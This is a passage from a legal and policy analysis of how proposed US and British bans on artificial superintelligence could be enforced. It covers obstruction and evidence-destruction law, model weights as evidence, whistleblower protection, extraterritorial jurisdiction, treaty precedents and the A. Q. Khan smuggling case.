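The main American statute is 18 USC 1519, *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*. It punishes anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record, document or tangible object to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The department that Sanders and Casar propose would be a federal agency, so the statute would cover its investigations even if their bill never mentioned evidence.

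Destroying records can be a crime even before an investigation exists. The Ninth Circuit's *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, covers a defendant who meant to obstruct a "contemplated" investigation. David Kernell, a student in Tennessee, broke into Sarah Palin's email account in 2008 and then deleted files from his computer before the FBI had contacted him. A jury convicted him under section 1519, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2012. His sentence was a year and a day, far below the maximum.

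18 USC 1512(c) also carries up to 20 years in prison. It covers a person who "corruptly" destroys a record or other object to keep it out of an official proceeding, such as a trial, a grand jury inquiry or a congressional hearing. The proceeding need not have started. Some appeals courts have held that an ordinary FBI investigation is not an official proceeding, so section 1519 usually fits early deletion better.

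Three Supreme Court decisions limit these laws. *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) concerned the accounting firm for Enron, an energy company that collapsed after hiding its debts. As an official inquiry approached, Andersen's managers reminded staff to follow the firm's document policy, and employees shredded Enron papers in bulk. The Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction under a related part of section 1512 because the jury had not been required to find that Andersen knew it was doing wrong and had a particular proceeding in mind. Appeals courts have not required the same link to a particular proceeding under section 1519, which Congress passed in 2002, after the shredding.

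*Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned a fishing captain who had his crew throw undersized grouper overboard after a federal officer told him to keep them as evidence. Five justices held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under section 1519, and four of them limited the term to objects used to record or preserve information. A hard drive full of model weights meets that test, and a court would probably treat the weights file itself as a record. AI chips mostly process information, so an executive who destroyed them could argue under *Yates* that section 1519 does not apply. Section 1512(c) would probably cover the chips, because it refers to any "other object".

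In *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a case about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the second half of section 1512(c) covers only conduct that impairs things used in a proceeding, such as records and objects. The section would still cover a laboratory director who wiped the logs, but not one who locked the doors against inspectors. Locking out inspectors might instead fall under a different law on obstructing agency proceedings, which carries a maximum of five years in prison.

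### Routine deletion and refusing to hand over files

Companies may lawfully delete old records on a schedule. In *Andersen*, the Court observed that policies for doing so are common and that businesses adopt them partly to keep information from others, including the government. It added that a manager ordinarily does nothing wrong by telling staff to follow a valid policy. But starting or speeding up deletion because investigators may be coming creates legal risk.

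A laboratory that adopts a short deletion period on its first day is harder to prosecute. Google's internal chats used to disappear after 24 hours unless an employee chose to save them. When the games company Epic sued Google over its app store, the judge told the jury in 2023 that it could infer that the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and Epic won. That was a civil case, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone had set the timer in order to obstruct an investigation. A law that set a minimum period for keeping records would avoid the argument about motive.

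An American company cannot withhold records by claiming a right against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no such right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held by five votes to four that an employee who keeps company records must produce them even if they incriminate him personally. Prosecutors may not tell the jury that he handed them over, but they can use what the records contain.

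English law lets companies claim the privilege against self-incrimination, but it gives little protection to documents that already exist. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had acted unfairly by relying on answers that inspectors investigating a company takeover had forced a businessman to give. But it said the privilege does not cover material, such as documents, that exists independently of the suspect's will.

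ControlAI's draft would let inspectors demand explanations (section 25), make it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse (section 30), and allow the government to use the information in prosecutions (section 37). Under *Saunders*, a court would probably exclude a suspect's compelled answers from his own trial. Parliament has written that exclusion into other laws since *Saunders*, and it should do so here so that inspectors know what they can use.

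### The British draft on concealment and inspection

The draft's four main clauses on evidence apply at different times. Section 19 makes it an offence to give false information under the rules on computing supply and precautions, or to destroy, alter or conceal information that those rules require people to keep or provide. The accused must have intended to conceal something relevant to the Act. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

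Section 19 is much narrower than its American counterpart. It protects a cloud provider's customer register, but it would protect a developer's chats, code or checkpoints only if ministers required the developer to keep them. The draft doesn't expressly let ministers require this. They might argue that record-keeping is one of the "precautions" they can prescribe, but the wording mainly concerns data filtering and training methods.

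Section 27 partly closes this gap. The Home Secretary could serve a preservation notice on anyone who holds potentially relevant information, equipment or data, including a cloud company or an outside tester as well as the developer. The recipient could not delete or change the material for the stated period. But the notice protects only what still exists when it arrives, so a laboratory that heard about an investigation could delete its chats before receiving one.

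Under section 25, the government could send inspectors to premises subject to the monitoring rules, or wherever it has reasonable grounds to suspect ASI development or automated AI research. Inspectors could copy records and operate the AI system themselves. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass the next inspection. Inspectors could not use this power to enter a private home, even if an engineer kept the only surviving copy of the code there, but police with a search warrant could enter.

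Section 30 sets a maximum sentence of two years for obstructing an inspector or ignoring a preservation notice without a reasonable excuse. This is easier to prove than the section 19 offence, because the prosecution need not show an intention to conceal. Still, two years is very short compared with the life sentence for developing ASI.

Existing English law makes the difference less stark. Perverting the course of justice is a common-law offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and it can cover destroying evidence before the police begin to investigate. In *R v Rafique* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of men who had disposed of evidence at that stage, after a fatal shooting. In practice sentences are far shorter, and the official sentencing guideline goes up only to seven years. A prosecutor could use the offence against an executive who wiped a training cluster,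 but would have little reason to expect a sentence close to life.

### When deletion shortens the expected sentence

The following numbers are invented. An executive has committed an offence that carries 20 years. His chance of conviction is 60% if the logs survive and 20% if he deletes them. Deletion is a separate offence, with a 50% chance of conviction. Every conviction leads to the full sentence, and if he is convicted of both offences, he serves the sentences one after the other.

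| Choice | Main offence | Deletion offence | Expected years in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the logs | 60% × 20 = 12 | None | 12 |
| Delete them, with a 2-year sentence for deletion | 20% × 20 = 4 | 50% × 2 = 1 | 5 |
| Delete them, with a 20-year sentence for deletion | 20% × 20 = 4 | 50% × 20 = 10 | 14 |

If deleting the logs carries a two-year sentence, deletion cuts his expected prison time from 12 years to five. The sentence would have to be 16 years to make deletion no better than keeping the logs, because a 50% chance of 16 years equals the eight expected years he avoids on the main offence. Even a 20-year sentence would be too short if the chance of conviction for deletion fell below 40%.

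The result also depends on how judges combine the sentences. If the executive served two 20-year terms at the same time, and the two verdicts were independent, his chance of at least one conviction after deleting the logs would be 60%. His expected sentence would then be 12 years, the same as if he had kept them. English guidelines generally favour consecutive sentences when someone tries to obstruct justice over another offence. A statute on ASI could expressly adopt the same approach.

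The simplest remedy is to match the two maximum sentences, and American law would come close to this without any change. The maximum under section 1519 is 20 years, the same as Sanders and Casar propose for violating the ban. The advisory federal sentencing guidelines also tie the punishment for obstruction to the seriousness of the crime the offender tried to hide. Parliament could add a more serious offence to section 19 for people who destroy records knowing that they concern forbidden work, and keep the two-year maximum for everyone else. Without that distinction, an engineer who deleted an embarrassing message could face the same sentence as the director who ordered the project.

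A court can also draw an adverse inference, treating the missing record as unfavourable to whoever destroyed it. Federal civil courts may do this for lost electronic files only if the party that lost them meant to keep them from the other side. In a criminal trial, jurors can treat deletion as a sign of guilt, but a judge cannot order them to presume that the missing records prove an element of the crime. The inference is less useful against junior staff, who may have had no say in the deletion.

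Third-party logging deals with the problem more directly. If a cloud company keeps its own copy of the logs, the executive's chance of conviction stays at 60% whatever he deletes. His expected sentence after deletion is then 13 years, 12 for the main offence and one for the deletion, so deleting no longer helps him, even at the two-year maximum. The rule would also have to cover laboratories that own their data centres, perhaps by requiring them to send logs to an independent body every day.

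Developers will object that such logs expose trade secrets. The logs keep much of their value even if the outside body receives only a cryptographic hash of each one, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The developer holds the log itself, and an inspector can later check that it matches the hash. A hash can't restore a deleted log, but it proves that the log existed. The outside body could also receive a few basic figures in full, such as chip numbers and hours.

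The 2002 Act that created section 1519 also requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers about clients for five years, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of advanced models, would make developers report incidents and submit to independent verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has been reworking the bill to add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement. If those auditors had to keep copies of what they saw, prosecutors would have a source of evidence that the developer could not erase.

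### When the evidence is itself dangerous

Model weights differ from most evidence because someone who steals them can run the system. Keeping them for trial is therefore risky, but destroying them may remove the proof that the system was dangerous.

After a conviction, section 17 of the British draft requires the court to order the forfeiture to the government of any relevant "development or deployment artefact", which includes weights, backups, code, training data and hardware. The court must then order the artefact's destruction unless it is satisfied that keeping specified items is necessary for evidence or investigation. The court, rather than the developer, therefore decides when the evidence may be destroyed. An appeal or a second suspect's pending trial would be a good reason to wait.

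The draft is less clear about what happens before a conviction. A preservation notice could forbid a developer from deleting weights that an emergency direction under section 29 ordered it to destroy. Obeying the emergency direction would presumably be a reasonable excuse for breaking the notice, but the draft should specify which order takes priority. The draft also doesn't provide for forfeiture if the case ends in an acquittal or never reaches trial, even if everyone agrees that the model is too dangerous to keep.

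A workable rule would require the developer to stop the system, report it and leave the weights alone until an inspector arrives. The government could then move an encrypted copy to a computer with no outside connection, record its hash, and destroy every other copy it could find. Experts for both sides would test that copy under supervision. If it was still too dangerous to keep until the trial, a judge could approve early destruction and let the jury see recordings of the tests. American drug investigators similarly destroy most of a large seizure before trial and keep samples. Part of a model usually won't run on its own, so the recordings would have to replace the sample.

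The logs and messages are far less dangerous and should be kept for as long as anyone might need them. A government can weaken its own prosecution by destroying too much, as Switzerland did when it destroyed the Tinner family's nuclear-smuggling files.

A developer who panics and deletes a dangerous model without telling anyone may have no intent to obstruct, which Section 1519 requires. An honest fear of the model would therefore be a defence if the jury believed it. A jury would be much more likely to believe a developer who had kept the test results and called the authorities before deleting the model.

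Section 17 goes too far in requiring hardware to be destroyed. At $30,000 a chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips is worth about $3 billion, and wiping the machines would remove the model without destroying the hardware. The draft also makes no exception for innocent owners, so a cloud company deceived by a customer could lose its chips. Parliament should limit compulsory destruction to the model and the material needed to rebuild it, and let the court return or sell the rest.

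### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

People inside a project can tell prosecutors where the surviving files are and what they mean, but these people may be guilty themselves. Section 23 of the draft therefore offers reduced liability to anyone who materially helps the authorities identify, investigate or prosecute another person's offence. The informant must come forward before coming under investigation for the same or a related offence.

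The draft does not say how large the reduction would be. An engineer facing a possible life sentence might not confess in return for an unspecified reduction that ministers could later change. The draft also doesn't exclude ringleaders, so a chief executive could report his own staff and claim the reduction. American antitrust policy denies corporate immunity to a company that clearly led a cartel or forced others to join.

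Section 24 would require ministers to set up secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers to reach a law enforcement authority, extend the protections of the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, and make retaliation a crime. People who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent breaches would be immune from prosecution "under this Part".

Those three words are probably a drafting mistake. Section 24 is in Part 4 of the draft, but the offences of developing ASI and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. Read literally, section 24 would give no immunity to an engineer who committed one of those offences directly. Someone liable only as a participant might get immunity, because section 22, which creates that liability, is in Part 4. Replacing "this Part" with "this Act" would solve the problem.

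American proposals concentrate on protecting whistleblowers' jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to a September 2026 New York Times report recounted in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), other OpenAI staff warned executives that the company was supervising its model tests poorly, but the executives put the release schedule first.

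No general federal whistleblower law covers private-sector employees. Federal protections usually depend on the type of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. California's 2025 AI law protects some safety warnings, but only those about risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

A ban would give these employees more legal protection by making it illegal to build ASI. California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of state or federal statutes, would then cover most staff at the large laboratories there. A federal statute, 18 USC 1513(e), already makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, but the statute does not give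 the employee a right to sue.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced with members of both parties. It would protect people who report violations of federal law on AI, security weaknesses, or an AI company's failure to deal with a specific danger. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. Unlike the securities regulator's programme, the bill offers no rewards. It also gives no immunity from prosecution, so an engineer who had knowingly helped to build ASI could still go to prison after reporting it, even if the bill protected her job.

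The bill is not law. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees. Congress had not finished the defence bill by mid-November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

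### Evidence from cartels and ordinary crime

The best evidence on rewarding confession comes from cartels, in which competing companies secretly agree to fix prices. In August 1993 the US Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to the first company that confessed before an investigation, and to its executives who cooperated. The economist Nathan Miller studied the results in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), using every federal indictment and similar charge against cartels over about 20 years.

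Miller could not count undiscovered cartels, so he looked at how the number of discoveries changed over time. If leniency makes cartels easier to detect, discoveries should jump when the policy starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level because there are fewer left to find. Both changes appeared in the data. He fitted a mathematical model to the data and estimated that leniency had raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%.

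These effects are large, but the estimates depend on the model, and there was no comparable group of cartels outside the new policy. Other changes to enforcement in the 1990s, such as heavier fines, might explain part of the result. Leniency also suits cartels unusually well because each member is a separate company that may profit from betraying its rivals, so members race to confess first. When a banned AI project is inside one company, management can discourage reporting by monitoring staff and sharing the proceeds with them. Miller's result probably applies better where the project depends on a cloud company, a chip broker and an outside investor, each of whom could report the others.

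Research on ordinary crime supports spending more effort on detection than on longer sentences. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. It found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences deters much more crime.

There are some strong studies on each side of that comparison. David Lee and Justin McCrary used Florida arrest records to see whether young people committed fewer serious crimes once they turned 18 and faced much harsher adult sentences. They estimated that the odds of offending fell by about 2%, and could rule out a fall of 11% or more. In an experiment in Minneapolis, Lawrence Sherman and David Weisburd randomly assigned extra police patrols to half of 110 places with frequent crime. Calls about crime fell by between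 6% and 13% compared with the other places.

A long sentence might deter executives more than Florida teenagers, because executives plan further ahead, take legal advice and have more to lose. The research also measures changes in crimes that happen thousands of times, while one successful violation of an ASI ban might be too many. A 59% fall in violations would be a great success in antitrust enforcement, but under an ASI ban the remaining violations could still cause a catastrophe.

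Nagin's conclusion is compatible with the case for matching the two sentences, because the deletion calculation compares the choices of someone who has already committed the main offence. But it suggests introducing independent logs and a reliable promise of immunity first, because they increase the chance of discovering the project at all, and can do so while there is still time to stop the training run. Raising the two-year maximum costs the government almost nothing, but it works only if prosecutors can prove the deletion.

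## Projects that move abroad or belong to a state

A project that leaves the country may escape the ban. British inspectors can't enter a data centre in another state without that state's consent, and British police can't arrest anyone there. A British court could still punish the people involved, but only if the ban covers what they did abroad and they can be brought before the court.

### Punishing conduct abroad

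International law lets a state punish crimes on its territory, including crimes directed from elsewhere. A state may also punish its nationals for what they do abroad. English courts, for example, can try a British citizen for a murder committed in any country. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that attack its security or basic functions, such as counterfeiting its currency. Universal jurisdiction lets any state try a few crimes, such as piracy and torture, wherever they happen.

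The protective principle suits an ASI ban fairly well, because the British draft defines ASI by its ability to defeat the British state. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept Britain trying American engineers for work that is lawful in California. Universal jurisdiction depends on wide agreement that an act is a crime against everyone, and governments have no such agreement about ASI.

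Even a court with jurisdiction usually needs the defendant to be present for trial. Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Governments insist on this rule because they don't want their police to arrest people for doing what their own law allows. The treaty between Britain and the United States also requires that the offense carry a possible sentence of at least a year in both countries.

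In 2008 the House of Lords refused to extradite Ian Norris, a British executive, to the United States for price-fixing, because price-fixing alone was not a crime in Britain at the time of his alleged conduct. American prosecutors had also accused him of obstructing their investigation, which was a crime in both countries. Britain extradited him on those charges in 2010, and an American court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. An ASI developer might likewise be easier to extradite for destroying records than for building ASI.

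Two countries that both passed bans might still not extradite offenders to each other. If an American executive broke the computing limit during the pause and fled to London, a British judge would ask whether the same conduct would be criminal in Britain. It might not be, because ControlAI's draft has no computing limit. Some countries, including China, also refuse to extradite their own citizens.

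### Section 38 of the British draft

Under section 38 of ControlAI's draft, an offence requires activities in the United Kingdom. A person counts as engaging in those activities if he "directs, controls or materially influences" them from elsewhere, or causes them to happen. An executive who approves a forbidden training run in London could be guilty without leaving California. The court may consider the executive's power to approve funding, allocate staff or computing power, set technical goals or end the project.

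Section 38(4) excludes activities "carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom". A British researcher who leaves London for a forbidden project in the Gulf therefore commits no offence under the section if all the work happens there, even if she takes a decade of expertise with her.

The position is less clear for an engineer in Leeds who writes training code for a data centre abroad. Activities count as British if "a substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the country. If the court looks only at her own activities, they count, because all of them take place in Leeds. If it looks at the whole project, her part may be too small to count, since she may be one of 500 engineers. The first reading seems better, since section 7 makes it an offence to facilitate the development of ASI and the draft's definition does not depend on where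 the system is. But the draft should settle the point explicitly, because it carries life imprisonment.

Prosecutors could not rely on section 22, on participants, when a project is wholly foreign. The section requires another person to have committed an offence under the Act, and the people abroad have not committed one. To prosecute a recruiter in London who staffed the project, they would have to charge him with facilitation.

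Existing British weapons law goes much further. The offences in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 and the nuclear offence in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 apply to British nationals and companies anywhere. Section 50 of the 2001 Act also makes it an offence to help a foreigner develop such weapons overseas.

Parliament could copy the nationality rule from weapons law, but some British citizens who work openly at American AI companies might then become criminals at home for research that American law permits. This problem rarely arises with weapons. The rule would also not cover a French researcher who left a London laboratory with a British colleague to do the same work abroad. A fairer version would cover British nationals and companies but exempt work under a foreign licensing system that ministers had approved.

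### The reach of the American bill

The American ban applies to any "person or entity", according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate. Neither the release nor the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar contains a rule on conduct abroad. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, a rule the Supreme Court restated in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). General words like "any person" don't overcome this presumption.

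If a ban didn't say whether it applied abroad, prosecutors would have one good argument that it did. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), the Supreme Court allowed charges over a fraud planned at sea, reasoning that the government's right to defend itself would mean little if the laws protecting it stopped at the border. The same reasoning might cover a ban on AI systems that could overthrow the government. Congress could make this argument unnecessary by copying the Atomic Energy Act, whose ban applies to anyone "inside or outside of the United States".

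Hawley's decoupling bill in the U.S. Senate shows how an American AI law could apply to people abroad, because its ban on research in China depends on the researcher's ties to the United States. But China is the only foreign country it covers.

The Sanders and Casar bill relies on diplomacy rather than a rule on nationals. It would direct American policy towards international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

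### What weapons treaties already require

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, closes the gap left by section 38. Article VII requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do. Each member must also extend that law to its nationals anywhere in the world and give legal assistance to other members. A chemist therefore can't escape liability by moving to a country with weaker laws, although his own country still has to catch him.

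Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, applies to every member of the United Nations, including states that had refused to sign weapons treaties. It requires them to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Those laws must also cover attempts, assistance and finance. The resolution doesn't set penalties or require states to apply the laws to what their nationals do abroad, and many states have been slow to pass them.

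UN Security Council Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which leaves out government programmes. A similar resolution on ASI could make private projects illegal almost everywhere without waiting years for ratification, but the United States and China could each veto it.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for an ASI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit in the American pause, and monitor training above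 10²².

MIRI's *Summary* sets out the obligations states would have to one another. Article I bars a state from building ASI or letting anyone in its jurisdiction work towards it. Article V requires states to move any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, into a monitored facility. Such a cluster cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect well-funded university laboratories as well as large companies. Article VIII covers research that could bring ASI closer or make cheating harder to detect, including better training methods and more efficient chips.

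Article IX uses criminal law to enforce the research restrictions. In the annotated version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, each state must "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate but strong enough to deter. Each state must also change its laws if necessary and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

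An international body could interview researchers and monitor the jobs and whereabouts of those who had worked on restricted topics. This would be intrusive, since many of them would have broken no law. But at first there may be few enough people to make this manageable. The same version cites a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

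Article IX refers only to "domestic" researchers. It has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that states must extend their criminal law to nationals abroad. Monitors might learn that a researcher had moved to a country outside the agreement, but her own country might have no crime to charge her with. Negotiators could add such a rule in one sentence.

Governments could also pay researchers to stay. MIRI cites the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in the 1990s. Such a programme needs no extradition treaty and may persuade researchers whom a foreign government would never extradite.

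Article XII deals with states and groups that try to build ASI despite the prohibition. Members could respond with trade restrictions, visa bans and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks. These measures would put pressure on a project without establishing anyone's guilt.

### Whether building ASI could be a crime against humanity

A note in the annotated version suggests that states explore expanding the definition of crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". Courts in many countries can already try such crimes wherever they happen, so the change could make it hard for a developer to find refuge.

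The present law on crimes against humanity does not cover training an AI model. Article 7 of the Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, requires an act such as murder, enslavement or torture. The act must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, under the policy of a state or organisation, and the accused must know of the attack. Training a model is not one of the listed acts, and it is not by itself an attack on civilians.

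The mental element is a further obstacle. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must mean to cause the harm or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events, so recklessness is not enough. A developer who thinks ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and hopes it won't, clearly does not meet this standard. Article 22 also forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy.

The statute's members could amend it, but the amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. The United States and China have not joined the court, so it could not try their citizens for work done at home unless the Security Council referred the case, and both countries can veto a referral. The United Nations plans to negotiate a separate treaty on crimes against humanity in 2028 and 2029, but the current draft largely copies the existing definition.

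The crime of aggression is a closer model because it applies to leaders who plan or prepare an unlawful war, but it still requires a state to have actually committed an act of aggression. A new treaty that defined the ASI offence directly and obliged every member to prosecute or extradite suspects would probably achieve more than stretching a term that people associate with mass murder.

### The Khan network

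The best test of such laws is the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked on uranium-enrichment centrifuges for a Dutch contractor. The network used workshops and middlemen in several countries to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. In October 2003 Western governments had the German-owned ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge parts for Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts, and Malaysia then had no general export-control law covering such goods.

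| Person | Country that dealt with the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | No trial; pardoned in 2004, then under house arrest until 2009 |
| B. S. A. Tahir, Khan's main organiser | Malaysia | No trial; about four years' detention under a security law |
| Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Germany | Five and a half years in 2008, after an earlier trial collapsed |
| Gerhard Wisser, German businessman | South Africa | 18 years in 2007, all suspended |
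| Daniel Geiges, Swiss engineer | South Africa | 13 years in 2008, all suspended |
| Urs Tinner, Swiss engineer | Switzerland | 50 months in 2012 |
| Marco Tinner, his brother | Switzerland | 41 months in 2012 |
| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Switzerland | 24 months in 2012, suspended |

Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him almost at once. Pakistan regarded him as the father of its bomb and never let foreign investigators question him in person. Suppliers and middlemen went to court instead, and their sentences were light given that they had helped several states towards nuclear weapons.

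The Swiss government's own actions undermined the case against the Tinners. Investigators had seized the Tinners' files, which included designs for a nuclear weapon. In November 2007 the government ordered the files destroyed, saying the designs might reach terrorists. The brothers had also worked with the CIA, and the government refused to let prosecutors pursue them for helping a foreign intelligence service. A parliamentary committee later criticised the destruction, and copies of some files turned up in the prosecutors' archives. The case ended in a plea agreement nearly nine years after the seizure of the ship. The brothers did not return to prison because they had already served their terms while awaiting trial.

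An ASI prosecution could easily run into the same problems. A government may protect a scientist it admires or needs, and its intelligence service may have informants in the project whom it doesn't want to expose in court. Nine years would also be far too long. The seizure of the ship, and Libya's decision to give up its programme two months later, did more to stop Libya from getting a bomb than any of the trials.

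### A treaty crime applied too widely

*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows the opposite danger, that a treaty crime can cover too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her friend pregnant. Bond spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

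All nine justices agreed that the conviction should be overturned. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant to treat a local assault as a chemical weapons crime, though the statute's words covered almost any harmful chemical. The other three would have ruled on constitutional grounds. The Court did not decide how far a treaty can expand the powers of Congress.

A ban on large training runs would probably survive a legal challenge, because those runs involve interstate trade in chips and computing services, which Congress can regulate without a treaty. The American bill's precursor rules are more open to challenge. If prosecutors charged a student for training a small model to bluff at poker, on the ground that it could deceive humans, a court might well follow *Bond* and read the rule narrowly.

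### When the developer is a government

National nuclear laws usually forbid private weapons but make an exception for the government's own. ControlAI's British ASI draft makes no such exception. Under English law, an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes government departments, unless it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Sections 11 and 16 of the draft therefore state that Parts 2 and 3, which contain the main prohibitions, bind the Crown.

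Part 4, which covers penalties, inspections and suspension notices, has no clause binding the Crown. The Ministry of Defence would break the law by building ASI, but it could argue that inspectors had no power to enter its laboratory. Its staff would probably be personally liable, since working for the Crown does not normally excuse a crime. The Home Secretary would also have to investigate a cabinet colleague. Parliament should extend Part 4 to the Crown and give these inspections to an independent body, which section 31 already allows the Home Secretary to designate.

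American courts presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the federal government, as the Supreme Court held in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The bill also uses the word "entity", which might cover the Pentagon, but Congress would do better to name federal agencies. Even then, a president who wanted the project could pardon the people who ran it.

Foreign officials have further protection. In the *Arrest Warrant* case (2002), the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is immune from criminal trial in another country's courts, even for crimes against humanity. Heads of state and government have the same immunity. Lower-ranking officials and former leaders are generally immune for official acts, with disputed exceptions for the most serious international crimes. The director of a foreign government's AI programme could therefore visit London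 with little risk of being convicted for work done at home.

State-owned companies are easier to prosecute. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act did not protect Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, from criminal charges of helping Iran evade sanctions. Prosecutors might rely on that ruling to charge a state-owned laboratory that bought American chips through front companies.

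### Whether a national ban only moves the work

Critics of a national ban argue that it would hand the lead to less careful developers. Supporters of a worldwide halt partly agree. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. They thought that if the two countries made an agreement without global enforcement, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough judgements from people who want a global treaty, but they give reason to doubt that either bill is sufficient.

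Moving abroad is harder than the objection suggests, at least for an American project. The project would need a country willing to host it and a new supply of chips, whose export the United States can restrict. A third proposal before the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would block exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards. Britain has much less influence over the hardware. A British ban would mainly affect researchers, and section 38 lets them leave.

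Both bills treat a national ban as a step towards an international agreement. ControlAI's draft could not bind other governments, but it would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition, with inspections and measures to induce other states to join. She would have to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year.

Reciprocal limits have some support. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would favour a pause or slowdown if other countries did the same, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's Senate office. Such statements commit them to little until other countries act. *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, reports that a British parliamentary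 committee has called for an international convention on AI, although the committee wants a regulator with power to halt dangerous work rather than a ban on ASI.

National bans have led to treaties before. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Nine years later it helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, which cut production worldwide and restricted trade with countries that did not join. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, while superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

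Human cloning is a discouraging precedent for a treaty. Many countries had banned cloning babies by the early 2000s, and hardly any government defended it. Treaty talks still failed because one group of states also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, and the United Nations adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005. ControlAI's draft would have Britain seek a treaty on precursors as well as ASI, and including precursors could divide governments in the same way.

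## Punishing the company and holding its directors to account

A researcher can leave the country more easily than a company can move its data centres, customers and bank accounts, so prosecutors may be able to punish the company when the people responsible are out of reach. They first have to show that the company itself committed a crime, which requires a rule about whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. ControlAI's draft contains no such rule, so the general law would apply.

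### Whose acts count as the company's

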